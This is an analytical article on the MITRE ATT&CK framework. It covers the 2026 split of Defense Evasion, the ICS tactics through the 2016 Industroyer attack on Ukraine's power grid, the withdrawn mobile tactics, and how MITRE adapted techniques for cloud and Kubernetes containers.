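The change applied to cloud automatically because the cloud platforms belong to Enterprise. Defense Impairment includes disabling a cloud service's activity log, changing a cloud firewall, and deleting a virtual machine to remove evidence. Many people would call that deletion hiding, so the boundary between the two new tactics takes some learning.

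Mobile and ICS did not adopt this change. In September 2026 MITRE's mobile matrix still had a single Defense Evasion column, with 17 techniques, and in August MITRE still defined ICS Evasion as trying to avoid security defences. The October release did not change the number of tactics in either domain.

Enterprise's split of Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment complicates comparisons with Mobile and ICS. If an attacker disables a security program on a laptop and another on a phone, an analyst would now record the first under Defense Impairment and the second under Defense Evasion, although the two actions are much the same. A chart by tactic would show a difference that comes entirely from the labels. The safest remedy is to add Stealth and Defense Impairment together before comparing Enterprise with Mobile or ICS. Splitting the Mobile or ICS figures instead would require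 a fresh judgement about each technique. The hybrid matrix that Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues built in 2020 has a related problem, since it merged Defense Evasion and ICS Evasion into one column.

The split can also distort comparisons over time. According to D3 Security, Stealth inherited the identifier TA0005 from Defense Evasion, so a program that counts techniques by tactic identifier will treat the two as one tactic. Its totals may fall in 2026 because the tactic became narrower, even though, as D3 Security notes, no adversary behaved differently on the day of the release. Security teams also have to update their own labels. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains how users of its monitoring software can find the custom rules that the split affects, and warns that they can no longer assign a rule to a tactic from an earlier version.

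MITRE could also split Evasion in ICS, but doing so might not be worth the trouble. ICS already separates hiding from some kinds of sabotage. *Inhibit Response Function (TA0107)*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, contrasts Evasion with the more intrusive act of preventing a response to a known danger. Evasion had only seven techniques at launch, and not all of them would be easy to sort. Masquerading, or making something malicious look legitimate, would go under Stealth. Spoof Reporting Message, in which an attacker sends operators false readings, could go under either tactic, because it conceals the attacker's actions and leaves operators with instruments they cannot trust.

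## New tactics for attacks on industrial processes

Three tactics in the ICS matrix concern effects on the plant itself. Inhibit Response Function covers stopping alarms, safety systems and operators from responding to danger. Impair Process Control covers disrupting or manipulating the control of the process, and Impact covers the resulting harm, such as lost production or damaged equipment. The Enterprise matrix also has an Impact tactic, so sources disagree about whether MITRE added two or three tactics for industrial plants.

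### Two additions or three

MITRE added the Impact tactic to Enterprise in 2019 because more attackers were damaging systems instead of stealing from them. Strom and colleagues cite targeted ransomware, malware that wipes disks, tampering with financial transactions, and large denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable to its users. MITRE limited the tactic to attacks on the availability of information and systems, such as overwriting the part of a disk that a computer needs to start up, or on their integrity, such as changing a balance in a bank's database. It labels each technique in the tactic with one or the other.

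Tripwire counts two new ICS tactics, Inhibit Response Function and Impair Process Control, in line with the 2019 change. Forescout's count of three does not reflect that change. WaterISAC's notice for water utilities, *MITRE Releases ATT&CK for ICS as Common Lexicon for Industrial Cyber Defense* (2020), gives the same two as examples of tactics unique to ICS.

Forescout's comparison was out of date, but its count of three new tactics is defensible. MITRE began work on the ICS matrix in 2017, when Enterprise had no Impact tactic, so all three would have been new for much of the drafting. The Enterprise and ICS Impact tactics also cover different kinds of harm, which is why Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues kept them separate in their hybrid matrix. Enterprise lacked only two of the tactic names, but an analyst who already knows Enterprise still has three tactics to learn.

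### What Enterprise had no place for

A simple industrial process might use a pump to fill a water tank. A controller sets how long the pump runs, an alarm sounds if the water rises too high, and an operator watches the level on a screen.

An attacker who wants the tank to overflow has to keep the alarm quiet. Enterprise covered switching off security software, which protects computers from intruders. The tank's alarm protects the plant from an overflow, whatever causes it, and no Enterprise tactic covered the goal of stopping such a safeguard from working. MITRE defines Inhibit Response Function as preventing safety, protection, quality assurance and operator intervention from responding to a failure, hazard or unsafe state. Its techniques include:

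- Alarm Suppression, which stops an alarm from reaching the operators, perhaps while the rest of the reporting system works normally.
- Block Communications, which keeps operators' commands from reaching a device or the device's reports from reaching the operators.
- Change Credential, which locks engineers out of a device by changing its password. They may have to reset the device completely or replace it.

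Defenders can easily miss this kind of interference because safeguards are idle most of the time. The alarm on the tank, for example, may appear to work until the water reaches it.

The attacker also has to make the pump run for too long. Enterprise Impact includes changes to stored data, but only as harm to the data itself. A longer running time is a tiny change to a controller's data, and it matters because it controls how long the pump runs. Impair Process Control covers the attacker's goal of making the physical process go wrong. MITRE's *Modify Parameter* (2020) uses almost the same example, a setting for the number of seconds that a motor should run, and its procedure examples include attacks on US water utilities in 2026.

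An attacker can also leave the pump's settings alone and send it an unauthorised command. MITRE's *Impair Process Control* describes such messages as telling a device to act outside its intended function, or when the conditions for the action haven't been met. In Brute Force I/O, a cruder technique, the attacker repeatedly changes a controller's inputs or outputs. Dragos' *MITRE ATT&CK for ICS* explains that an attacker who works through the full range can disturb a process without selecting particular inputs or outputs. This can wear out equipment or damage whatever is downstream of it, according to MITRE's *Brute Force I/O* (2020).

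The Impact tactic covers what the plant loses in an attack. Enterprise could describe an encrypted computer in the control room, but not the operators' inability to see the tank or the flood that followed. ICS Impact adds Denial of View, a temporary loss of the operators' sight of the process, and Denial of Control, a temporary loss of their ability to adjust it. It also adds Damage to Property, which covers harm to equipment and the surroundings. Attacks can injure people as well. MITRE's *Manipulation of Control* (2020) describes a Polish student who derailed four trams in Łódź by recording and replaying the tram system's signals. The resulting emergency stops injured twelve people.

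### Where one tactic ends and another begins

MITRE describes Evasion as passive and Inhibit Response Function as more intrusive, a difference of degree that CISA repeats. The attacker's aim distinguishes the two tactics more clearly. An attacker who disguises a malicious program is trying to hide the intrusion. An attacker who silences the tank's alarm wants to stop operators from dealing with the rising water, and may not care whether they later discover the intrusion.

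The test doesn't settle every case. MITRE lists Rootkit, software that hides other programs, under Inhibit Response Function, although its description is almost entirely about hiding. Enterprise has a stricter rule for deleted files. Strom and colleagues put deletion to avoid detection under Defense Evasion and reserve Data Destruction for attackers who want to do damage. In ICS, MITRE lists Data Destruction under Inhibit Response Function, and its description also covers intruders removing their own files to leave fewer traces.

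Impair Process Control covers the attacker's action, and Impact covers its result. If an engineer notices the pump's new running time and corrects it before the pump starts, the attacker has impaired control without any impact. An attacker can also cause an impact without impairing control, for example by wiping the operator's computer, which causes a loss of view even if the pump keeps running normally.

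These tactics often occur together. According to CISA's text, interference with a process tends to show in the product or the surroundings, so attackers may disable safeguards at the same time to let the damage develop. The text's definition of Impact names Impair Process Control as the tactic that hinders safeguards and alarms, but this is evidently a mistake for Inhibit Response Function.

A false reading is hard to classify at both boundaries. An attacker might make the tank appear half full when it is about to overflow. If the attacker has already altered the pump's settings and wants to keep the operator from suspecting anything, the false reading is Evasion. If the controller uses the reading to decide when to stop the pump, the pump will keep running, and the reading is Impair Process Control. Both uses appear in MITRE's *Unauthorized Message*.

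The false reading might also keep the alarm from sounding, which fits the definition of Inhibit Response Function. But MITRE lists no technique for false readings under that tactic. The closest techniques cover blocking a report and changing an alarm's settings. The operator's mistaken belief about the level is Manipulation of View, and the flood is Damage to Property, both techniques under the Impact tactic.

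An analyst should therefore classify the false reading by its purpose, using both tactics if it served both purposes, and add Impact entries only for effects that followed. This requires some knowledge of the plant, because a recording of the network traffic can show that the reading was false but not whether a person or a controller was relying on it.

### The 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid

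Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, attackers launched Industroyer, the first known malware built to attack a power grid, at the Pivnichna substation outside Kyiv. The city and the surrounding region lost power for just over an hour, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). OT Security Notes (2026) puts the loss at about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the city's consumption.

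In the MITRE case study *Detection Engineering in Industrial Control Systems*, McFail, Hanna and Rebori-Carretero (2021) work through the attack to develop ways of detecting similar ones. They link it to Sandworm Team, a group in Russian military intelligence, and summarise it under seven of the ICS tactics. Idaho National Laboratory divides the attack into 33 steps and includes four tactics that the MITRE summary leaves out. Both studies rely on public reports, which have gaps. For example, no public report explains how the attackers obtained some of the device addresses that their software needed.

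The attackers had probably been in the utility's office network for months. The laboratory thinks they got in early in 2016 with malicious email attachments, and says they began capturing passwords on 1 December. The MITRE study uses *Initial Access* for the later step into the substation's network. The attackers probably took that step with stolen credentials, either through a machine connected to both networks or over a remote connection. The laboratory puts the malicious attachment under Initial Access because it believes the person who opened it was using a machine on both networks. A defender following the MITRE study would monitor connections between the two networks, while one following the laboratory would start with email.

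*Execution*, *Persistence*, *Lateral Movement* and *Command and Control* are the four tactics that only the laboratory includes. The attackers created two accounts with names that suggested routine administration and tried to use them to log in to more than 100 machines. They also reached old database servers that could communicate with the workstations that controlled the electrical equipment. McFail and colleagues were struck by how quickly the attackers found these servers and infer that a specialist team had taken over by then.

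For *Evasion*, the attackers named their files after communication protocols common in the power industry, and changed the file extensions while copying them between machines. In a related step, they ran commands through a feature of the database servers. ATT&CK's entry associates that feature with Persistence, but McFail and colleagues disagree because they found no sign that the attackers used it to keep their access. They think the attackers wanted to get past defences that monitor commands, so they chose a technique from Enterprise's Defense Evasion. Like many such choices, theirs is plausible but rests on a guess about motive.

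*Discovery* and *Collection* came next. Industroyer had separate modules for four protocols. Some searched the network for suitable devices and looked for names associated with circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. Finding a device counts as Discovery, and reading whether its breakers were open or closed counts as Collection.

McFail and colleagues suggest that defenders sort an attacker's behaviour into "Profile" (gathering information) and "Act" (causing an effect), then look for the Profile steps so that they can stop the attacker before the Act steps. Industroyer shows a limit of this advice. One of its modules could send switching commands to a whole range of addresses and use the replies to learn which were real. Because the same commands gathered information and did the damage, defenders had no chance to catch the information gathering before the damage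 began.

Under *Inhibit Response Function*, one module stopped the program that normally communicated with the controllers. The module sent its own commands through one of the workstation's serial ports, which connect a computer directly to equipment, and held other ports open so that no other program could use them. Operators could then no longer use that workstation to correct the situation or receive reports. An hour or two later, another module wiped files from the Windows machines to make recovery harder.

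The blackout itself belongs under *Impair Process Control*. Industroyer sent the controllers commands to change the state of the breakers, and one module switched the breakers off, on and off again. McFail and colleagues stress that the commands were valid. The controllers worked as designed, but the commands came from attackers.

Under *Impact*, the laboratory records a denial of view and of control while the malware held the ports, and a loss of both after the wiping. It records the opened breakers as Manipulation of Control.

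The account above follows the order of the matrix's columns, which do not represent a timeline. The wiping falls under Inhibit Response Function, to the left of Impair Process Control, but it happened after the breakers had opened.

The attackers also tried to disable four protective relays, which detect faults on a power line and disconnect it. This failed because they had entered the relays' addresses incorrectly, but they seem to have planned something worse than the outage. Idaho National Laboratory thinks they expected the utility to restore power by hand without a full view of the grid. With the relays disabled, staff would have reconnected lines that had no automatic protection against excessive current, which could have damaged equipment.

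The laboratory's mapping still assigns four of its 33 steps to the relay attack, including one for Loss of Protection under the Impact tactic. Two more steps describe a backup way into the network that the attackers never used. The mapping records what the attackers had prepared as well as what they achieved, so its totals are a poor measure of the harm done in Kyiv.

### The blackout missing from the Enterprise entries

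MITRE's *Industroyer* (2021) maps the malware to 19 entries in the Enterprise matrix and 24 in the ICS matrix. Seventeen of the ICS entries fall under Inhibit Response Function, Impair Process Control or Impact. The table compares the two mappings for the main actions, using technique names that predate MITRE's April 2026 rewrite.

| Action | Enterprise entries | ICS entries |
|---|---|---|
| Search the network for devices | Network Service Discovery, Remote System Discovery, System Network Configuration Discovery | Network Connection Enumeration, Remote System Discovery, Remote System Information Discovery |
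| Read the state of the breakers | None | Monitor Process State |
| Take over the serial ports | None | Block Serial COM, Block Command Message, Block Reporting Message, Denial of Control, Denial of View |
| Switch the breakers | None | Unauthorized Command Message, Brute Force I/O, Manipulation of Control |
| Disable the protective relays (failed) | Endpoint Denial of Service | Activate Firmware Update Mode, Denial of Service, Device Restart/Shutdown, Loss of Protection |
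| Wipe files | Data Destruction, Service Stop | Data Destruction, Loss of Control, Loss of View |

An analyst with only the Enterprise entries would see malware that explored a Windows network, sent information back to its operators, destroyed files and could crash certain devices. It would look like a destructive attack on computers. The analyst could not tell from these entries that the attackers had opened circuit breakers and cut off the power.

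The Enterprise entry for the relays is accurate, since the attackers' tool was meant to make devices stop responding, but it omits what the devices were for. Unlike an unresponsive office printer, which is a nuisance, an unresponsive protective relay leaves a power line exposed to the next fault. For the wiping, Enterprise describes the damage to the computers well but has no way to record that the operators could no longer monitor the grid.

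Using both matrices doesn't guarantee a complete picture either. MITRE keeps separate pages for software and campaigns. The campaign page *2016 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* (2023) lists 21 Enterprise entries and six from ICS. The six cover actions such as running scripts, moving files and using valid accounts, and none belongs to the three tactics about the plant. The breaker commands that cut the power are on the linked software page for Industroyer, so a report on the blackout that copies only the campaign's list of techniques will omit them.

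### Consequences listed as techniques

MITRE defines a technique as how an attacker achieves a goal "by performing an action". Loss of View and Loss of Productivity and Revenue aren't actions. Critics can fairly object that much of the ICS Impact column lists results, and that the actions producing them are already elsewhere in the matrix. The entry for Manipulation of Control even lists methods, such as sending a false command or changing the value that a controller tries to maintain.

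This matters most when people count techniques. MITRE and Idaho National Laboratory both record Industroyer's takeover of the serial ports, a single action, as five techniques under two tactics. A defender who learned to detect that action could claim to cover five more techniques. Removing the entries that describe consequences would only partly solve this, because only two of the five are under Impact. The other three, under Inhibit Response Function, separately describe blocking the port, the commands and the reports.

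MITRE concedes that Theft of Operational Information and similar entries may not be detectable in themselves. It adds that defenders may be able to detect or limit the behaviour behind them. Strom and colleagues offer some support for naming techniques by their results, writing that a technique's name should focus on what the attacker achieves and giving Credential Dumping as an example. However, a defender can tell what the attacker did from that name, but not from Loss of View.

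The best argument for listing consequences as well as actions is that some consequences have their own defences. In a copy of the ATT&CK data on Hugging Face, the measures against Loss of Safety include mechanical protection such as interlocks and rupture disks. A rupture disk is a thin plate that bursts to release dangerous pressure. It works whether the pressure rose because of a changed setting, a false reading or a method that nobody has catalogued yet. If the matrix listed only actions, this advice would have to appear under every action that might raise the pressure, and it would still miss the unknown ones.

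An attack can also affect a plant without targeting its industrial equipment, as in Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues' example of the encrypted workstation. Analysts can use the Loss of View entry to connect the Enterprise technique with its effect on the plant.

The reply works well for Loss of Safety and Loss of View, which identify what engineers need to protect. It is much weaker for Loss of Productivity and Revenue, which could follow from almost any serious attack and so doesn't help engineers choose a defence. Keeping the consequences in the matrix is reasonable, but anyone measuring how many techniques a defence covers should count them separately from the actions.

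## Mobile tactics that were added and later withdrawn

MITRE has withdrawn two tactics that it created for phones, Network Effects and Remote Service Effects, but has kept the two it created for industrial processes. The withdrawn tactics covered attacks in which someone tracks a phone or intercepts its traffic without taking over the device. Several of these attacks are still in the Mobile matrix, under tactics that the Enterprise matrix also has.

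### The first mobile model

The Mobile model that MITRE released in 2017 was laid out differently from Enterprise. Its technique identifiers began with MOB-T, and it had separate tables for getting into a device and for "network-based effects". Some of its headings described the attacker's route to the phone. In a copy of the early data kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, malicious text messages are listed under a heading for exploiting a phone via the cellular network. That heading does not specify the attacker's goal, which might be to steal data, spy on the owner or run up charges.

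Many of MITRE's entries also pointed to the Mobile Threat Catalogue from NIST, the US government's standards institute. The entry for radio jamming, for example, cited four of NIST's threats: two to cellular networks, one to local wireless networks and one to GPS. MITRE kept those references when it rewrote the entry in 2022.

### Possible threats and observed attacks

According to NIST's *Mobile Threat Catalogue Overview*, the agency's engineers compiled the catalogue by reviewing the literature on mobile security and looking for threats to each layer of a phone's technology, to its communications and to its supply chain. They adapted a standard risk assessment method, which normally estimates how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do to a particular system. They left out those estimates because NIST was assessing mobile technology in general.

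NIST counts any event that could do harm as a threat, so a weakness that researchers have demonstrated once can appear beside a fraud that criminals commit every day. NIST provides a field for examples but doesn't rank the threats. This suits someone designing a phone or writing a security policy, who wants to know everything that could go wrong. A security team deciding what to look for this week has more use for a record of what attackers do, which ATT&CK is meant to provide.

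MITRE could find possible entries for the Mobile matrix in NIST's list, but needed other evidence that attackers had used a method. For jamming, it cited news reports about people caught blocking phone signals, including a man who did it from his car and a Florida teacher who did it to students. These were real uses, though they hardly resemble the intrusions MITRE built ATT&CK for. MITRE's entry on getting past a lock screen relied partly on demonstrations, such as fooling a fingerprint reader.

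NIST also sorts its catalogue mostly by parts of the technology, such as applications, cellular networks, GPS and payments, whereas ATT&CK's columns are supposed to represent attackers' goals. MITRE's early heading about the cellular network would have suited NIST's catalogue better than ATT&CK, and the two tactics MITRE created next had a similar problem.

### Attacks that never touch the phone

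Phone companies exchange messages over Signalling System No. 7 (SS7) to set up calls, deliver texts and locate phones on the network. An attacker who can pose as part of another company's network can request a phone's location and may receive it. No malicious program runs on the phone, so neither its owner nor a security app can detect the attack there.

An attacker can also target a phone through an online account. Phone makers let owners locate, lock or wipe a lost device from a website, and employers manage staff phones through similar services. Someone who has stolen the password can use these services as the owner or employer would, and may also gain access to backups of the phone's data.

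Such attacks are awkward for a scheme designed around intruders who have broken into a system. The attacker has no foothold on the phone, so has no need to keep one or to gain higher permissions there. In October 2018, MITRE turned the table of network-based effects into two tactics:

- **Network Effects.** The attacker is trying to "intercept or manipulate network traffic to or from a device", according to MITRE's *Network Effects*.
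- **Remote Service Effects.** The attacker is trying to "control or monitor the device using remote services", according to MITRE's *Remote Service Effects*.

A longer description of Network Effects from CISA adds that attackers can use these techniques to achieve their objectives "without access to the mobile device itself". Tracking through SS7 fits this description better than the shorter one, because the attacker queries the network and may not interfere with the phone's own traffic.

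### Where the attacks went in 2022

On 25 April 2022, MITRE published a trial version of a reorganised Mobile matrix but kept the previous version as the official one. According to the change log for that release, MITRE moved jamming from Network Effects to Impact. The reorganised matrix probably became official by October 2022, because a technique that it removed was last included in version 11 of ATT&CK, which ended on 24 October.

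MITRE does not explain in the release notes or on the tactics' pages why it withdrew the two tactics. The most likely reason is that it wanted Mobile to match Enterprise, which had no equivalent of either one. MITRE had already renamed one mobile technique, Malicious Web Content, to match Enterprise. In 2022 it changed Standard Cryptographic Protocol to Encrypted Channel, and Jamming or Denial of Service to Network Denial of Service, both names that Enterprise already used.

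The trial version also introduced sub-techniques to Mobile. MITRE turned four separate techniques for reading a phone's calendar, call log, contacts and text messages into sub-techniques of a single entry. It grouped location techniques in much the same way. *Mobile ATT&CK Matrix*, a copy of the matrix from the security company Glexia, lists Location Tracking under Collection with two sub-techniques, one for SS7 and one for device management services.

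| Attack | Withdrawn tactic that it fits | Entry after the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming a phone's signal | Network Effects | Network Denial of Service, under Impact |
| Intercepting traffic with a fake base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network | Network Effects | Adversary-in-the-Middle |
| Tracking a phone through SS7 | Network Effects | Location Tracking: Impersonate SS7 Nodes, under Collection |
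| Tracking a phone through a management service | Remote Service Effects | Location Tracking: Remote Device Management Services, under Collection |

### A goal or a position

An attacker who wants to locate a journalist could trick the journalist into installing a malicious app, query the phone network through SS7, or log in to the journalist's account with the phone's maker. The goal is the same, but by the 2018 definitions the three methods belong under Collection, Network Effects and Remote Service Effects, respectively. An analyst who wanted to know how often attackers tracked people would have had to search all three columns.

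Network Effects also combined attacks with different goals. An attacker who jams a signal wants to stop communication, while one who sets up a fake base station often wants to read it. Both work from outside the phone. The two tactics therefore described the attacker's position more than the goal.

Attackers rarely intercept traffic for its own sake, although MITRE's short definition of Network Effects describes interception as something an attacker tries to do. In its entry for Adversary-in-the-Middle, MITRE presents interception as support for later steps, such as altering data or blocking a service.

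The tactics for industrial plants are better justified than the withdrawn mobile ones. Jamming and tracking could both fit under existing tactics, but no existing tactic covered aims such as silencing a tank's alarm.

The attacker's position still affects who can stop the attack. An employer can check which apps on staff phones have location permission, but it usually has to rely on the phone company to notice or block a false SS7 query. The reorganisation obscured this difference. MITRE's 2022 text for Location Tracking described tracking by apps "on the compromised device", although the SS7 sub-technique needs neither an app nor a compromised device.

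MITRE also labeled mobile techniques by the access they require. Until 2022, jamming had the label "Without Adversary Device Access". MITRE then changed it to "Post-Adversary Device Access", which is wrong because the rewritten entry describes a handheld jammer that affects devices within range. MITRE still introduces the Mobile matrix as covering network-based effects that attackers can achieve without access to the device, but anyone who filtered for "Without Adversary Device Access" would miss jamming. MITRE was right to withdraw the tactics, but it should have kept the old label, which recorded the attacker's position without treating it as a goal.

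### The return of Abuse Accessibility Features

MITRE has also withdrawn individual mobile techniques and later reversed those decisions. Android's accessibility features help people with disabilities use their phones. Some apps that provide this help need permission to read the screen or press buttons for the user, and malicious apps ask for the same permission.

MITRE's *Abuse Accessibility Features* (2017) lists eight malicious programs that have misused Android's accessibility features. FluBot used them to steal passwords, resist removal and send text messages that helped it spread. Chameleon used them to give itself more permissions, switch the phone from biometric to PIN unlocking, and disable Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner.

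MITRE restored this technique in October 2025 and noted that it had last appeared in version 6. It must therefore have been withdrawn by version 7, in July 2020, but MITRE's *Updates July 2020* (2020) lists no withdrawn mobile techniques. The same notes give a reason for every Enterprise technique withdrawn in that release. Some were redundant or too general, and others had not been used enough in real attacks.

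MITRE probably did not withdraw the accessibility technique for lack of evidence. Before July 2020, its entry for Screen Capture already described apps that used accessibility services to read the screen, and cited a 2019 report on the Monokle spyware. More examples have accumulated since.

The more important change seems to be how MITRE divides up the behaviour. Without a technique for accessibility abuse, analysts had to record each use of the permission separately, for example as screen capture or keylogging (recording what someone types). In the restored entry, MITRE acknowledges the overlap with Keylogging but explains that this technique "captures the overall abuse of accessibility features".

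The broader entry is useful because all eight programs depend on the same permission. A user who refuses it can block them all, whatever the attacker's goal. MITRE also suggests looking for apps that monitor activity in unusually many other apps, which would be odd for an accessibility tool with a single purpose. Grouping attacks by method works for a technique, though it was a poor basis for a tactic. The drawback is that one keylogger may now count under two techniques.

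### The return of delivery outside the app store

In October 2026, MITRE restored the technique Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, which had last appeared in version 11. It covers directing people to a malicious app outside the official stores, for instance through a link in a text message, an email attachment or a third-party store.

MITRE's *Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means* (2018) has 36 procedure examples, and 33 of them cite only reports published between 2013 and 2020, so MITRE had plenty of evidence when it withdrew the technique. The other three examples, for StrongPity, KoSpy and NGate, cite reports from 2023 or later. NGate's operators distributed it through fake websites, some of which imitated banks. These later examples show that attackers still use the method, but they add little to the argument that it belonged in the catalogue.

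MITRE changed the entry's wording. An older version, *Deliver Malicious App via Other Means*, survives in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures. It describes installing an app from outside an authorised store and notes that many phones allow installation only from such a store. The restored entry begins with the attacker directing the victim to a download, so an analyst can record an attempt even if the phone blocks the installation.

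The new entry also includes advice on detection. On managed Android phones, defenders can look for an app package that arrives through a browser or messaging app and match it with a later installation on the same device. Under the advice for iPhones, an app from outside Apple's store isn't suspicious for that reason alone, since it may be an authorised company app or come from an alternative marketplace. This advice gives defenders a way to act on the technique, although MITRE does not cite it as the reason for the restoration.

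The entry still needs tidying. It belongs to Initial Access, but five of its examples (Bread, GolfSpy, Pallas, SimBad and Twitoor) describe only malware's ability to install more apps, which it would do after reaching the phone. MITRE also states that preventive controls cannot easily stop this kind of attack, although restricting a phone to authorised app stores, which the older version mentioned, often can. Organisations that manage their employees' phones should consider that restriction before relying on detection.

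## Fitting techniques to cloud, containers and industrial devices

When ATT&CK has no obvious place for a newly reported behaviour, MITRE can widen an existing technique or sub-technique, add a sub-technique, or create a new technique. The choice affects what defenders can claim to detect. It also affects how analysts count attacks, as it did with the misuse of Android's accessibility features.

### MITRE's questions about a new behaviour

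Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is not always clear. They suggest comparing the new behaviour with existing entries on six points:

- the attacker's goal
- the action, including what triggers it
- who uses it, and whether different groups use it differently
- what it requires or affects, such as files and permissions
- the data that defenders need to detect it
- the measures that would prevent it

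A new behaviour usually belongs in an existing entry if attackers carry it out, and defenders counter it, in much the same way as the behaviour already described there. A specific way of performing a known technique may become a sub-technique. The case for a new technique is strongest when the action is different and defenders need different data or measures. Strom and colleagues also ask whether a red team and defenders would each treat the behaviour separately. The two groups may disagree, and the paper gives no rule for resolving this.

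Each sub-technique has only one parent, which makes the data easier to maintain. A sub-technique can serve fewer goals than its parent. In 2020, for example, Process Injection came under both Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation, but its sub-technique Process Hollowing came only under Defense Evasion. Some techniques have no sub-techniques because they don't divide naturally. MITRE decided against a sub-technique for every operating system, which would have produced near-identical entries for local accounts on Windows, macOS and Linux.

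Adding a platform to an existing technique is the least disruptive choice, but users can miss the change. MITRE gives each technique a two-part version number. A change to what the technique covers raises the first part, but adding a platform raises only the second, just as adding a citation does. Someone who reviews only the major changes may not notice that a technique for office computers now also applies to cloud services.

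### The first cloud techniques

In October 2019, MITRE published 36 cloud techniques, some new and some updated. Applying the questions to a few common attacks shows why MITRE needed both.

Attackers who mine cryptocurrency on a company's rented cloud machines have the same goal as those who do it on office computers, which is to use computing power that someone else pays for. ATT&CK's existing technique for this, Resource Hijacking, therefore needs only a wider description to cover the cloud, where the first warning may be an unexpectedly large bill.

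Logging in to a cloud account with a stolen password is also much like logging in to an office computer with one, but the cloud provider keeps the login records, so defenders have to look there instead. A sub-technique suits this case, and Valid Accounts has separate ones for cloud accounts, local accounts (which work on one computer) and domain accounts (which work across a company's network).

Stealing an application access token is harder to fit into an existing entry. The attacker may get into someone's account by persuading them to approve a malicious application, without seeing their password. Changing the password may not cancel the token, so the company may have to withdraw the application's access instead. These differences in the attacker's action and the remedy justify a separate technique.

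### From provider names to functions

MITRE chose its first cloud platforms from contributors' suggestions and incident reports, and said it would revise the selection as threats changed. The table shows the main revisions.

| Release | Rented infrastructure | Online software and accounts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud Platform | Software as a service, Office 365, Azure AD |
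| April 2021 | Infrastructure as a service | Software as a service, Office 365, Azure AD, Google Workspace |
| October 2024 | Infrastructure as a service | Software as a service, and platforms defined by function, such as identity providers |

The 2021 merger came out of a research project. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK for Cloud*, the new arrangement matched how organisations use the cloud. MITRE applied the idea unevenly at first. It removed three product names from one part of the cloud, but the same release added a matrix for another product, Google Workspace, as Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v9 is out and includes ATT&CK for Containers* (2021) reports.

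An attacker who creates a new machine to mine cryptocurrency behaves in much the same way on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's infrastructure. With one platform for all providers, MITRE has fewer labels to maintain, a company that uses two providers can compare attacks on both, and customers of a smaller provider can see that the entry applies to them. The catalogue also goes out of date more slowly. For example, Microsoft has since renamed Azure AD, but identity providers still do the same job.

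Neutral wording hides some details that defenders need. Each provider has its own names for logs and permissions, so security teams have to translate general advice into their provider's settings. A general label can also make the evidence look broader than it is. If every known case of a technique involved Amazon's service, a reader who sees only "infrastructure as a service" can't tell that nobody has reported the technique elsewhere. A program can easily change "Amazon Web Services" to the general term, but finding the original provider again requires going back to the incident report.

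MITRE can avoid much of this loss by keeping names and definitions neutral and putting provider-specific details in the procedure examples and technical references. The Center's project also overhauled the descriptions of the data defenders can collect from cloud services, where the differences between providers matter most.

### Adapting Microsoft's Kubernetes matrix

For containers, the Center could work from a threat matrix that Microsoft had published for Kubernetes, software that starts, stops and manages containers across many servers. The matrix was one of the first attempts to describe systematically how an attacker might target Kubernetes. It looked like ATT&CK, but many of its techniques came from research and had not necessarily been used in an attack.

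In a joint post by Microsoft and the Center, Ante and Bajzek explain that the Center first asked whether there was enough public evidence to justify a container matrix. If there had been too little, it would have published a report on the known attacks instead. The researchers soon found more than enough.

They then checked the entries in Microsoft's matrix against threat intelligence, meaning reports of what attackers have done. If an entry had enough support, they looked for an existing Enterprise technique that covered it and added something new only if they found none. The table gives an example of each outcome.

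| Microsoft's entry | Decision | Entry in ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed sensitive interfaces | Use an existing technique | External Remote Services |
| Kubernetes CronJob | Add a sub-technique | Scheduled Task/Job: Container Orchestration Job |
| HostPath mount, and writable volume mounts on the host | Create a technique | Escape to Host |
| CoreDNS poisoning | Leave out | None |

Administrators sometimes leave a Kubernetes management interface open to the internet, and an attacker who finds it can enter through it. The Enterprise matrix already had a technique for attackers who enter a network through its remote access services. A separate technique would have given defenders little new information, because the attacker's goal and action are similar in both cases, and so is the main remedy, restricting who can reach the service.

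A Kubernetes CronJob runs a container at set times. Attackers can use it to keep a malicious program running, just as they use the Windows Task Scheduler, so the behaviour belongs under Scheduled Task/Job. But the schedule is in Kubernetes, and a defender who watches only the schedulers on individual servers will miss it. Because detecting it requires different data, a separate sub-technique is justified.

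Escape to Host covers breaking out of a container onto the server it runs on, which an ordinary office program has no need to do. A container should keep its contents apart from the server, but administrators can give it access to folders there, and an attacker may be able to use that access to get out. Microsoft had one entry for this kind of access and another for writable folders. The Center combined them under a name that describes the result, so the technique can also cover other ways out of a container.

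Containers in Kubernetes use the CoreDNS service to find one another by name, so an attacker who tampered with its answers could redirect their traffic. Ante and Bajzek describe this as a possible attack that nobody had yet seen in the wild, so it stayed out of ATT&CK. That decision may have been provisional, because CoreDNS poisoning appeared in an updated version of Microsoft's matrix and the ATT&CK team still had to assess that version's new material. MITRE's written rules also let it include techniques from published research that attackers seem likely to adopt, even without known attacks.

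One cryptocurrency mining campaign shows how the screening worked. Microsoft had seen the attackers use six techniques from its matrix, including using an exposed interface, creating a new container, and naming a container to resemble a legitimate one. The Center mapped the first to External Remote Services, made the second a new technique called Deploy Container, and placed the third under an existing sub-technique of Masquerading.

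The Center also had to set the limits of the container matrix. Microsoft listed several forms of lateral movement, including routes from Kubernetes into other systems. The Center treated these routes as moves between ATT&CK platforms, such as from containers to the cloud. Both of those platforms are in the Enterprise matrix, so an analyst can still record the whole attack there.

According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK for Containers*, one platform covers both attacks on individual containers, such as those run with Docker, and attacks on the software that manages them, such as Kubernetes. This makes sense because an intruder in Kubernetes can create or enter containers. But some techniques, such as Container Orchestration Job, don't apply to a company that uses Docker alone.

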